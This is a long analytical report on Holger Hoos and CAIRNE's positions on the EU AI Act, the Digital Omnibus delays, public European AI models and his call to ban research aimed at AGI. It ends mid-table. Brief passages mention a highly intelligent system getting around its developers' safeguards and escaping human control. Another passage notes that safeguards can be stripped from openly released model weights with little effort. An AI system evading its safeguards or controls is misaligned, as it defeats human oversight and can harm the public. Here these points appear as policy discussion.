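# Holger Hoos's views on the EU AI Act and AI regulation in Europe

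## Who is Holger Hoos, and what does the EU AI Act require?

Holger Hoos is a professor of artificial intelligence at RWTH Aachen University in Germany and the chair of CAIRNE, an association of European AI research laboratories. He has argued since 2018 that Europe should build more of its own AI, and CAIRNE has taken part in the debate over the EU AI Act since 2021. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. Hoos thinks AI needs rules, but that Europe will still depend on AI made elsewhere unless governments also put far more public money into research.

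Hoos researches algorithms that design and tune other algorithms. He is one of the originators of automated machine learning (AutoML), in which software makes choices that a specialist would otherwise make by hand, such as which learning method to use on a set of data and with what settings. He also works on stochastic local search, a family of methods that look for solutions to hard problems by making small, partly random changes to a candidate solution. According to his press kit, RWTH Aachen University's *Media Coverage Information Package for interview inquiries with Prof. Holger H. Hoos* (2025), this work aims to get better performance from fewer resources and to widen access to advanced methods. The press kit does not list training large language models among his interests, so he speaks about general-purpose models more as an AI researcher from a neighbouring field than as someone who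 builds them.

The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation selected him in November 2021 for a Humboldt Professorship, a €5 million award that brings researchers from abroad to German universities. According to the foundation, its support began in January 2022. At Aachen, he also directs the university's AI Center. He has kept a part-time professorship of machine learning at Leiden University in the Netherlands, according to Rise of AI's conference biography *Prof. Dr. Holger Hoos*. He is also an adjunct professor at the University of British Columbia in Canada.

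### The association and its interests

Hoos started the association with Morten Irgens, then vice rector of Oslo Metropolitan University, and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). They launched it on 18 June 2018 as CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe, with a vision document signed by 600 senior researchers and other backers, according to CLAIRE's *About* page. They timed the launch to follow two events that April, when 25 European countries pledged more money and coordination for AI research and the European Commission published plans worth about €20 billion. In DFKI's press release for the launch, *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*, Slusallek welcomed the money and asked that it support excellent research in every branch of AI, across all of Europe.

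In the same release, Hoos called for AI that "complements human intelligence rather than replaces it". The association calls this human-centred AI. In *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek wrote that such AI should augment what people can do, compensate for human bias and limitations, and protect the values that matter to European societies. They warned that AI could otherwise bring more bias, manipulation, invasion of privacy and job loss.

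The three founders also wanted an "AI manifesto" modelled on the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which scientists warned of nuclear war. It would set limits for responsible use, cover both human-level AI and specialised systems, and define how to assess whether a system stays within the limits. Hoos's programme thus included limits on AI from the start, almost three years before the Commission proposed a law, although the founders wanted principles and guidelines and did not ask for legislation.

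CLAIRE became a non-profit association under Belgian law in January 2020. It later learned that its acronym was already a trademark and changed it to CAIRNE, keeping the full name. L3S, a German research centre and member of the association, dates the change to 1 October 2024, so the association's statements on the draft AI Act appear under the name CLAIRE.

CAIRNE says its network includes more than 500 research groups and institutions, with over 27,000 employees in 39 countries, and that it represents "the interests of its members". Those interests include funding. The 2018 vision document called for funding aimed at existing scientific strengths, with a substantial part going to researchers based on their track record. In 2020, CLAIRE promised on its home page to work for a "major increase in funding". Laboratories already in the network would be among the first to benefit from such funding.

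This doesn't make the case for investment wrong, but a claim about what the money would achieve needs support from outside the association. The rules, by contrast, place fairly little burden on the members, because the AI Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before a product reaches the market. Unlike a start-up selling hiring software, a university laboratory can support strict rules and go on working much as before. Hoos and his colleagues were asking for money well before there was a draft law, so the request did not begin as a reply to regulation and probably would have continued without any.

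### Where Hoos has set out his views

Much of the detail on the law comes from the association CLAIRE. Its *Updates* page records that it sent the Commission extensive feedback on the draft Act in August 2021, when Hoos chaired the board, and a statement on European AI followed in June 2023. Hoos co-wrote statements of this sort, but they represent a large membership, so their wording may differ from what he would have written alone. The same caution applies to the seven recommendations to the German government from a meeting of Humboldt Professors in Aachen. JARA's *Summit Meeting of Alexander von Humboldt Professors* reports that 19 experts attended, including Hoos.

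The opinion pieces he writes with Irgens are closer to a personal view, though both men still sign as officers of the association. In *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a viewpoint published by CESAER, an association of universities of science and technology, they argue for a "CERN for AI", one large public research centre modelled on the physics laboratory.

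Hoos also speaks for himself in interviews, most of which are in German. The English version of the press kit lists 34 broadcast and print items up to September 2025 and marks four as English. Three of those four date from 2018, before the Commission proposed the Act, so a reader without German misses most of what he has told journalists since the Act came under discussion.

The kit also requires journalists to let Hoos approve or correct literal quotations, even at short notice. Where an outlet complied, a printed quotation is his considered wording, so it is good evidence of his position but weaker evidence of what he might concede under questioning. Such checks aren't possible in a live radio interview.

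### What the Act requires

The Act applies to companies and public bodies, wherever they are based, that put AI on the EU market or use it in the EU. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use one in their work. Systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for other systems, and most are at the lowest, where the Act adds no new duties.

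At the top are the uses that the Act bans outright. The Commission counts nine. They include:

- social scoring;
- manipulative AI that causes harm;
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases;
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces, with narrow exceptions.

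Most of the law concerns high-risk systems, the category below banned uses. An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, or be such a product itself, as with some medical software. Or its intended purpose may be on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, law enforcement and migration. In both cases, the classification depends on what the system is for, regardless of the technique it uses.

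The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep documentation, make human oversight possible and ensure adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. Before the provider sells the system, a conformity assessment must check that it meets these requirements. In some cases an independent body has to carry out the assessment, but otherwise the provider does it. Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

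Transparency duties apply to certain systems whether or not they are high-risk. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

A general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and go into many products, fits badly into a scheme that sorts systems by intended purpose. The Act therefore gives the providers of such models duties of their own. As the European Commission explains, they must:

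- document the model;
- pass information to companies that build on it;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation.

An extra tier covers the most advanced models, which could pose what the Act calls systemic risks, for example by enabling large cyberattacks or escaping human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider may persuade the Commission that a model above this threshold is not among the most advanced, and the Commission may also designate a model below it. Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent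 experts with input from nearly 1,000 stakeholders, gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply.

Suppose one company trains a large language model, a second builds a tool on it that sorts job applications, and a bank buys the tool. The first company has the duties for general-purpose models, the second has those of a high-risk provider, and the bank has those of a deployer. An applicant the bank rejects with the tool's help may have a right to an explanation. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by model providers, with the higher figure applying to large companies.

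### From the 2021 proposal to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, together with a plan for joint action on AI by the Commission and the member states, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. That draft came out more than a year before ChatGPT and had no chapter on general-purpose models. By late 2023 these models, which negotiators then called foundation models, had become one of the hardest points in the talks. The European Parliament wanted binding duties on their developers, while France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provisionally agreed on binding duties on 9 December 2023, after three days of final negotiations. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

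The Act's duties were to start in stages, with most of the high-risk rules due on 2 August 2026. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards. Following the standards is voluntary, but a provider that does so is presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what "adequate" data or oversight means. Many of the national arrangements for enforcing the Act were also late.

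In November 2025 the Commission responded with the Digital Omnibus, a set of proposals to simplify EU digital laws. The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on when standards or other guidance became available, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

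In December 2026, then, the bans, the transparency duties and the duties on general-purpose models apply, and the high-risk duties do not.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes |
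| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The postponement is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, but people may wait longer for protection. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, one lawfully sold unit exempts all later units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities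 must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

Some of the changes are permanent. Companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and need only take measures to support it. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the separate machinery law. Where other product laws already protect people equally well, the Commission can lift the overlapping duties in the AI Act. Medium-sized companies gain some of the concessions that small ones already had. Parliament and the Council maintain that none of this lowers the level of protection. For machinery, whether that is true depends on rules the Commission has until August 2028 to put in place.

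The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

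## Does Hoos think the AI Act is enough?

Hoos expects the Act to protect people from some harmful uses of AI, but he doesn't think rules alone can stop Europe from depending on AI built elsewhere. He and Morten Irgens made this argument in a statement for CLAIRE in June 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the text. CLAIRE had made part of the argument before the Act, telling the Commission in 2020 that rules needed to be accompanied by investment.

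### The reply to the 2020 White Paper

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a consultation document that proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses. CLAIRE welcomed it the next day. In DFKI's press release, *CLAIRE, the world's largest network for artificial intelligence research, welcomes new EU plan*, the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology backed the risk-based approach and was glad that the framework left room for future developments. In the same release, Hoos discussed the investment plans and the human-centred aims but did not comment on regulation.

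CLAIRE's detailed reply followed in June. According to AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020), the association largely endorsed the plans, and Hoos called the White Paper "a compelling blueprint" that still lacked important details. Seven of CLAIRE's ten recommendations are about research, funding, the uptake of AI and public awareness, and the other three relate to rules.

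In one of these, CLAIRE asked the EU to build ethics into AI from the design stage, as engineers had learned to do with privacy and safety. It wanted standards, metrics and legislation for this, along with institutions to audit, inspect and certify. That is quite a lot of regulation, and arguably more outside checking than the Act provides, since the Act lets many providers of high-risk AI assess their own systems.

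CLAIRE also recommended defining AI by behaviour that counts as intelligent in humans, and feared that an unusual definition would misdirect both the rules and research funding. The Commission's 2021 draft instead listed techniques, including statistical methods and search and optimisation, which covered a good deal of ordinary software. The final Act defines AI by whether a system infers from its input how to produce its output. This definition is narrower than the draft's but still differs from CLAIRE's proposal.

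The first recommendation on the list was swift and substantial investment alongside regulation. CLAIRE argued that Europe "cannot be a leader in AI regulation without being a leader in AI". Taken literally, this is doubtful, because the EU's data protection law became a model for other countries even though the largest internet companies were American.

A weaker and more plausible version is that writing and enforcing good rules for a technology takes people who know how it works. Lucie Flek, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, made a similar point on a panel with Hoos in November 2026. Winter (2026) reports in *AI-Revolution* that Flek argued Europe should work on large models partly to understand how they are developed. However, she was thinking of specialised applications, not supervision.

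CLAIRE sent the Commission separate feedback on the draft Act in August 2021, so the 2020 recommendations are not its assessment of the law's articles.

### The argument about dependence

Hoos and Irgens prepared CLAIRE's June 2023 statement, *AI made in Europe*, with contributions from five colleagues. They said the Act had attracted attention around the world and was likely to succeed, "at least to some measure", in protecting people and organisations from malicious and harmful uses of AI. But they said investment, the other half of the EU's AI strategy, had "mostly failed", and European AI had fallen further behind its competitors. The statement comes close to describing a Europe that led in regulation without leading in AI, which CLAIRE had thought impossible three years earlier.

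The favourable part of that judgement was a forecast about a law that was not yet finished. Most of that forecast is still untested, because the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply before December 2027.

As a product law, the Act sets conditions for selling and using AI in the EU. Those conditions determine whether a Californian company may sell there, but they don't give a European laboratory the computers or staff to build an alternative. Hoos and Irgens wrote that leadership in generative AI needs unified computing infrastructure on a scale that Europe lacked in both the public and private sectors.

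Developing a leading AI model cost about $5 million in 2021, and a single training run now costs about $500 million. Winter takes these figures from the 2026 report of AI100, a long-running study of AI whose standing committee includes Hoos.

Hoos and Irgens also held that AI, unlike electricity or the internet, "deeply incorporates societal values". A model's developers choose its training data, which requests it should refuse and how cautious its answers should be. If Europe builds few models of its own, companies elsewhere make most of these choices, and according to the statement they do so mostly for short-term profit. European authorities can then admit the product or keep it out, but they have little say in how it is designed. Hoos and Irgens described the result as an erosion of economic, strategic and cultural sovereignty.

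The contrast with the internet seems exaggerated, since a search engine's ranking or a social network's feed also reflects somebody's priorities. But the argument depends only on the choices mattering and being hard for a buyer to undo.

Healthcare is one of the statement's examples. Suppose a German hospital wants software that reads the notes on emergency patients and suggests who should see a doctor first, and a European company builds it on an American model. Once the high-risk duties start, the Act will help the hospital by requiring the company to manage the risks, use suitable data and make sure that staff can overrule the software. If the software misses heart attacks in women more often than in men, the company should find out before the hospital does.

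But neither the hospital nor the company chose what the underlying model learned from, or how readily it raises an alarm on weak evidence. The company can adjust some of this with further training, as far as the developer allows. If the developer retires the model, the company has to rebuild the product on another and retest it. If the developer doubles the price, the hospital has to pay more or stop using the product.

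Open models, which anyone can download and modify, solve part of the problem. The hospital could keep its own copy, so nobody could withdraw it or raise the price. According to the AI100 report, such models are only three to six months behind the leading ones. But most come from China and the US, and as Winter notes, anyone who builds on them inherits the developers' decisions and still depends on future releases.

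A European supplier would not automatically be better either. A company in Paris also has to make money, and a hospital in Porto would have little say over the company's training data. Hoos and Irgens seem to have recognised this, because they asked for a large public effort and did not rely on European companies alone. Their precedent was the human genome. When the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence it in the 1990s, a publicly funded project ensured that the knowledge was also available outside industry. Unlike the genome, which scientists could sequence once and publish, a leading AI model goes out of date within months, so a public effort would need continued funding.

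Hoos and Irgens also wrote that existing generative systems did not meet the EU's own requirements for trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Companies and public bodies were increasingly using them anyway. The best reason to connect the rules with investment may be that a regulator will hesitate to refuse a product that hospitals and ministries already rely on if it can't offer them a substitute. Hoos and Irgens do not make this argument explicitly in their statement.

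### Whether European law can shape foreign AI

Besides accepting or refusing a product, the EU can make the seller change it. Companies don't want to lose such a large market, and if making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two, they will build to the strictest rules they face, which are often the EU's. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. On this view, Europe can influence American AI without building its own.

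In the political version, other governments copy the law. The Observer Research Foundation's *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025) describes the Act as a potential "policy template for other states". Such copying would spread European ideas, but it would not show that any developer had changed a model because of them.

The commercial version has some weak points when applied to AI. It depends on separate regional versions being expensive to make, but a software company can often switch a feature off for one region. Meta went further in 2024 and withheld new multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. American companies also have less reason to adopt European standards at home now that their own government is moving away from regulation. Steakin (2025) reported in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses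 on deregulation, beating China* that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought American dominance through sweeping deregulation. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, so for now they give companies little to adapt to.

Still, the objection weakens Hoos and Irgens's case somewhat. If a developer documents its model or corrects a bias to sell in Europe, Europe has shaped the tool and done more than accept or reject it. But a law of this kind works by requiring tests and forbidding harms. It can't make anyone build the model a German hospital would have wanted, or make a developer stay in the market. Their argument about supply is therefore stronger than their argument about values.

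### Whether the rules hold European AI back

Industry groups explain Europe's weakness differently. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), published in the last weeks of the negotiations, asked lawmakers to give European AI "a fighting chance". DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association whose members include large American technology companies. The statement pointed out that only 8% of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75% for 2030, and that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (start-ups worth over $1 billion) came from the EU. The signatories objected to the handling of foundation models and to possible conflicts with existing sector-specific laws.

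The complaints grew once the Act was in force. In October 2025 the European AI Forum (2025), which speaks for European AI companies, argued that EU laws burden them in areas including transparency, access to data and cybersecurity. During the talks on the Digital Omnibus, ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* went further, arguing that Europe could strengthen its digital sovereignty only by removing unnecessary burdens. The statement cited estimates that regulatory compliance may cost around €500 billion a year, but that figure covers regulation in general and shows little about the AI Act.

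The Act's duties cannot have caused the gap, because DIGITALEUROPE's figures date from eight months before the Act entered into force. Other EU laws may have contributed, and so may the expectation of the Act, since a rule can deter investors years before it applies. Missing technical standards deter them further. BDI (2026), the German industry federation, asked for legal certainty, predictable timelines and workable obligations, which is a complaint more about how the EU has introduced the rules than about having them.

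Hoos and Irgens instead blamed how the EU funded AI. In their account, it spent too little and spread the money across too many fairly modest investments, mistakenly believing that coordinating them would produce large effects. They did not mention compliance costs. That may be an oversight, given that the Act exempts the research done by CLAIRE's own members. Their diagnosis would be stronger if it dealt with the start-ups that do have to comply.

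The two explanations overlap, and both can be partly true. Daniel Abbou, president of the European AI Forum, said in October 2025 that regulation alone would not create digital sovereignty, which is consistent with Hoos's view. But the two explanations lead to different policies. If compliance is the main obstacle, a lighter Act should bring more European AI without much new public money, whereas if Hoos is right, it would leave Europe about as dependent as before and with less protection.

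DIGITALEUROPE and Hoos also disagree about who should get AI funding. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) wanted a leaner Act and wanted the Commission's promised €50 billion to become "real business deals, not just more university R&D". Hoos has argued nearly the reverse. In an interview with the Humboldt Foundation's magazine (Scholl, *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*), he praised Canada for becoming an AI power on fairly modest investment by putting much of it into universities and basic research, and deliberately not into industry.

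Canada complicates the argument about dependence. It trained and supported some of the field's leading researchers, but American companies did much of the commercial development. Google, for instance, bought the start-up of the Toronto researcher Geoffrey Hinton in 2013. Excellent research alone evidently doesn't give a country control over the products. Hoos told Scholl that the pull of industry becomes a problem when the best people find far more attractive conditions there than a university can offer.

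Some AI researchers side with industry. *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) collects separate comments on a German government deal with the American chip maker Nvidia. Patrick Glauner, of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, thinks that computing capacity is not the main problem. He would cut regulation, make it easier to finance start-ups and concentrate on efficient models for industry and robotics. But he considers investments of a few hundred million euros far too small, so he agrees with Hoos about the scale of investment needed.

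### Trustworthy AI, American deregulation and the Omnibus

Hoos has long presented Europe's values as a possible commercial strength. He told Scholl that human-centred AI could be a major advantage for Germany and Europe. He said American centres had also taken up the idea, but Europe had a critical mass of people committed to it. He also saw "a huge gap" between the Commission's ambitions and what Europe was doing.

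The theme recurs in his 2025 media work. RWTH Aachen's *Informationspaket für Interviewanfragen mit Professor Holger H. Hoos* lists a January interview with the broadcaster Deutschlandfunk on the importance of European AI and a June podcast with the technology publisher heise on trustworthy AI from Europe. The headline on the podcast link describes trustworthy AI as Europe's chance. These entries show what he was asked about and are consistent with his earlier statements, but not whether he credits the Act with creating that chance.

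In principle it could help, because buyers often can't tell whether a system is trustworthy, and common standards with real checks would let a careful company prove that its system is. But foreign companies can meet the same standards, so the advantage would go to whoever meets them best, which again depends on having the capacity to build AI.

In September 2025 Hoos gave his university an interview about disappointment with AI in the US. According to JARA's *Disillusionment in the US*, he warned of a possible bubble because language models and projects such as self-driving cars were failing to meet expectations. He saw more promise in systems that assist people, and thought building them was an opportunity for Europe. His view of language models has since become harder to defend. AIhub reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most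 famous open problems in mathematics, which he had produced with the help of an AI model. Share prices may still be too high. But Europe can hardly count on American AI disappointing its users, and the dependence Hoos described in 2023 becomes more serious as foreign models improve.

His view of American deregulation is harder to establish. RWTH Aachen lists a Handelsblatt article of 28 July 2025 in which Hoos commented on the Action Plan that the White House had published five days earlier. The listing doesn't include his opinion of the plan, so it doesn't show whether he wants Europe to follow the American course or resist it.

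Neither Hoos nor CAIRNE appears to have taken a public position on the Digital Omnibus. CLAIRE asked for standards and certification in 2020, which is compatible with a delay that gives the standards bodies time to finish. But Hoos's diagnosis gives little reason to expect that delaying the Act's duties will lead to more European AI, and the delay postpones the protection that he and Irgens counted in the Act's favour. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that simplification should mean more precise rules and clear responsibilities instead of deregulation. Hoos might be most comfortable with that approach, but this is an inference from what CLAIRE wrote in 2020 and 2023, before the Omnibus was proposed.

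## How does Hoos want general-purpose models governed?

Hoos wants developers of general-purpose models to show outsiders how they make them, and he wants Europe to build such a model with public money. He has also called for a ban on research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in every intellectual field. Such a ban would go far beyond the AI Act. He said most of this in interviews and on a panel between spring 2023 and January 2024, and it doesn't amount to a detailed regulatory scheme.

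### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Hoos signed it. He explained in *Europe must invest in AI*, a Humboldt Foundation interview from the same year, that he wanted researchers to use the pause to find out where current systems were weak and what rules would reduce the risks.

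The interviewer asked whether six months was enough, given that the EU had already spent two years on the AI Act. Hoos said that more time would be better, but that it was unrealistic to hold back development for so long. He thought the letter mattered because it had got people publicly discussing whether such technology should be allowed to "run wild".

No leading laboratory paused, but the letter succeeded in getting people arguing. It did much less for Hoos's other aim of understanding the systems, since he was still complaining the following January that nobody understood them.

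He also said in the interview that public authorities should be responsible for product safety in AI, but he didn't say whether they should test products, license them or develop the tools for checking them. AI techniques already help engineers check that chips and software work properly, and he argued that code written by AI must be as free of errors as possible, because faulty software creates security risks.

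### A ban on research aimed at AGI

By the end of 2023 Hoos was asking for something more drastic. On 1 December he joined a press briefing on AGI with machine learning researchers Kristian Kersting (TU Darmstadt) and Marcus Liwicki (Luleå University of Technology) and media ethicist Jessica Heesen (University of Tübingen). Science Media Center Germany published the transcript as *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023).

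Negotiators were about a week from agreeing on the AI Act, and a dispute over foundation models had recently interrupted their talks. In Table.Media's interview *AI Act* (2023), Daniel Privitera, who heads the Center for AI Risks and Impacts, argued that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. Journalists at the briefing also asked about the Act, but the moderator saved those questions for another event, so the briefing doesn't show whether Hoos sided with the European Parliament or the German government in that dispute.

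Hoos called for a ban on research that aims to create AGI. He agreed with Kersting that AGI was still a long way off, but said society was nowhere near ready to handle it responsibly, however close it was.

Hoos expected AGI to make inequality much worse. Elon Musk had spoken of a robot that could do every human job in his factories, and Hoos asked how many people would still work there. Even if everyone could spend the day at the beach, he thought, many would lose the sense of purpose they get from work. He also feared a loss of control. He saw no technical reason for progress to stop once machines matched people, and he thought a very intelligent system could get around the safeguards its developers built in.

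Hoos thought Germany could ban research aimed at AGI in the way it bans human cloning. A German researcher who wanted to clone people would get no funding, no job at a public institution and probably none at a biotechnology company.

The comparison is limited because cloning a person is a distinct act, whereas a laboratory working towards AGI trains and tests models much as one building a better office assistant does. A ban that depends on the stated goal might mainly lead laboratories to stop stating that goal. A European ban also wouldn't stop OpenAI from doing the research in California. If OpenAI succeeded, Europe would depend on foreign AI even more than Hoos already feared, so the ban would need international agreement, which he did not discuss at the briefing.

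Kersting suspected that Germany's cloning ban already ruled out AGI, since he saw no difference between copying a person biologically and doing so in silicon. He also doubted that any system could solve every possible task, because many questions have no single right answer. His main worry was that talk of AGI distracted people from present problems. Hoos had compared AGI to an asteroid strike, a danger worth preparing for before anyone spots the asteroid. Kersting replied that nobody gives asteroids the same weight as climate change. Hoos accepted this and thought that some researchers should study the risks of AGI, but that the subject shouldn't dominate public debate.

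Heesen was more dismissive, calling it science fiction to imagine an AI that kills everyone who could get lung cancer because it was told to eliminate the disease. But she accepted that systems with some autonomy could get out of control, and treated this as a product safety issue.

Heesen and Hoos agreed more closely about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. Liwicki explained that developers usually do this by having people judge a model's answers and training it to give more of the ones they approve of. Heesen objected that right-wing populists have human values too. Hoos said the right question was whose values a company used. He saw no sign that OpenAI was trying to draw on a broad range of values. He didn't think anyone could expect that of a technology company, and wanted a wider public debate.

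But somebody has to turn such a debate into decisions about what a model should refuse to do. The public project that Hoos proposed a month later would put scientists, including social scientists, in charge. They would have no profit motive, but they might not represent the public.

### Risks from the systems already in use

Hoos told the briefing that part of the danger was already present, because people were relying on abilities that AI systems didn't have. He partly blamed the habit of saying "the AI", as if it were a person. He said people also judge one another's ability by how well they speak, and that ChatGPT was fluent but bad at reasoning.

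The coming elections worried him more than AGI did. About two billion people were due to vote in 2024, and for the first time, campaigns could use generative AI on a large scale to manipulate them. RWTH Aachen lists two related interviews from that year. In May he spoke to the newsroom CORRECTIV about chatbots before the European election, and on 27 June the online magazine Telepolis published an interview about AI in the election year. According to the Telepolis headline, apparently in his words, "we" released AI systems without understanding their risks well. He had wanted the 2023 pause to provide time to understand them.

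CLAIRE had made a similar complaint in its June 2023 statement, writing that the weaknesses of generative systems were poorly understood. It also thought these systems failed the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI. The seven requirements, which include human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and fairness, come from the 2019 expert guidelines. CLAIRE didn't test any particular model against them in the statement, so its view is an expert judgement without published evidence. The judgement is easiest to defend on transparency, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training data.

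Hoos went further in Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* (2024), saying that the large technology companies put restraints on their systems "more or less as band aids" and that nobody really understood the systems underneath. Developers usually train a model on an enormous amount of text, then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The later training changes what the model will readily say, but much of what it learned earlier may remain.

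There is good evidence that such restraints are shallow. The think tank Centre for Future Generations notes in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* that people can remove a model's safeguards with minimal effort once they have its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Thousands of these altered models are already in circulation. Still, restraints that stop most users are worth having. A public laboratory would probably need them too, since nobody yet knows how to build a large model that people fully understand.

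### The public model he would build instead

Hoos told Science|Business that the EU should build its own model and make it open source, so that companies could adapt it and develop new products. He wanted it to be more trustworthy and transparent than American models. It would handle images and video as well as text, and be trained on material in many languages so that it better reflected cultural differences.

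He also wanted models to be trained on smaller, carefully selected collections of data, which he was convinced could achieve more. AI companies had collected huge amounts of text and pictures without asking the writers and artists, which he called "predatory". His example of a better approach was DeepL, a German company whose translations competed with Google's because, he argued, it used better data. It's less clear that a small collection would be enough for a general-purpose model, which has to handle questions its developers never thought of, while DeepL only had to translate.

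The project would also avoid what Hoos called the "scandalous" exploitation of low-paid workers in Kenya, whose feedback helped make ChatGPT's answers more acceptable. He acknowledged that this would cost more.

Hoos thought existing models made too many mistakes and doubted that more training would easily fix them. He wanted to add logical reasoning. At the December briefing he had pointed out that AI systems strong in logic already existed and that chip makers relied on them to check their designs. Nobody had yet found a sensible way to combine these systems with large language models.

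Hoos wanted the whole process behind a model to be transparent, and open source alone would not satisfy him. He told the briefing that releasing a model doesn't show how it works, what data it learned from or how it will behave when it matters. Heesen was more sceptical about transparency. She said she couldn't explain exactly how her desk lamp worked, but it worked anyway. She thought people needed technology that experts could inspect and that had to pass standard checks before sale. The two positions are compatible if the openness Hoos wants is mainly for researchers and regulators.

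Kersting also wanted Europe to build open models in public hands, but he thought some might have to be large, while Hoos preferred smaller systems, partly to save energy. Kersting, who said he had invested in the German AI company Aleph Alpha, expected companies to develop closed models from the open ones, because it's hard to make money when everything is open.

In February 2026, the EU launched a competition to train a leading European model with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). A group led by the Italian company Domyn won in June with plans for an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages, according to MLex's *EU funds open-source AI model to advance global position* (2026). The languages and the open release fit what Hoos asked for, but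 the size does not, and a company is leading the work.

### Would a public model be safe?

Hoos told Science|Business that a public model would be safer than the existing ones, since its developers would aim for transparency and trustworthiness and wouldn't rush it out to satisfy investors. Some safety researchers think nobody should build another powerful model, because people might lose control of it.

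This is a reasonable answer to the worry about commercial haste, although governments that had spent billions to catch up with America might also be impatient. It doesn't answer the worry about control, because Hoos had said at the briefing a month earlier that an intelligent enough system could defeat its safeguards, and careful developers could face that problem too. He might reply that he wants systems that assist people, not AGI, but a model that reasons logically and handles text, images and video would be more general than the ones he was criticising.

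The other objection is to the open release, because some scientists fear that terrorists could remove the safeguards from an open model and use it to develop biological weapons. Science|Business reports no reply from Hoos. The transparent process he wants would help researchers find flaws, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change or withdraw it.

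Yet Europe has a good reason to want a model that nobody can withdraw. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) cites the US government's decision in June 2026 to suspend access to Anthropic's most capable models on national security grounds, though it lifted the controls within weeks. Open weights would protect European users against such decisions, but they would also make mistakes permanent, and this drawback becomes more serious as models become more capable.

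A public laboratory might be able to compromise by publishing its test results and letting outside researchers study the model on the laboratory's computers, but keeping the weights private if the model proved able to help with biological weapons. It could also leave detailed material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, which would suit Hoos's preference for carefully selected data. He proposed neither measure in the interview or at the briefing, and keeping the weights private would give up some of the independence he wants the model to provide.

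### His criteria and the Act's duties

Hoos does not appear to have compared his criteria with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The comparison below is this report's interpretation of what he said in 2023 and January 2024.

| What Hoos asked for | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
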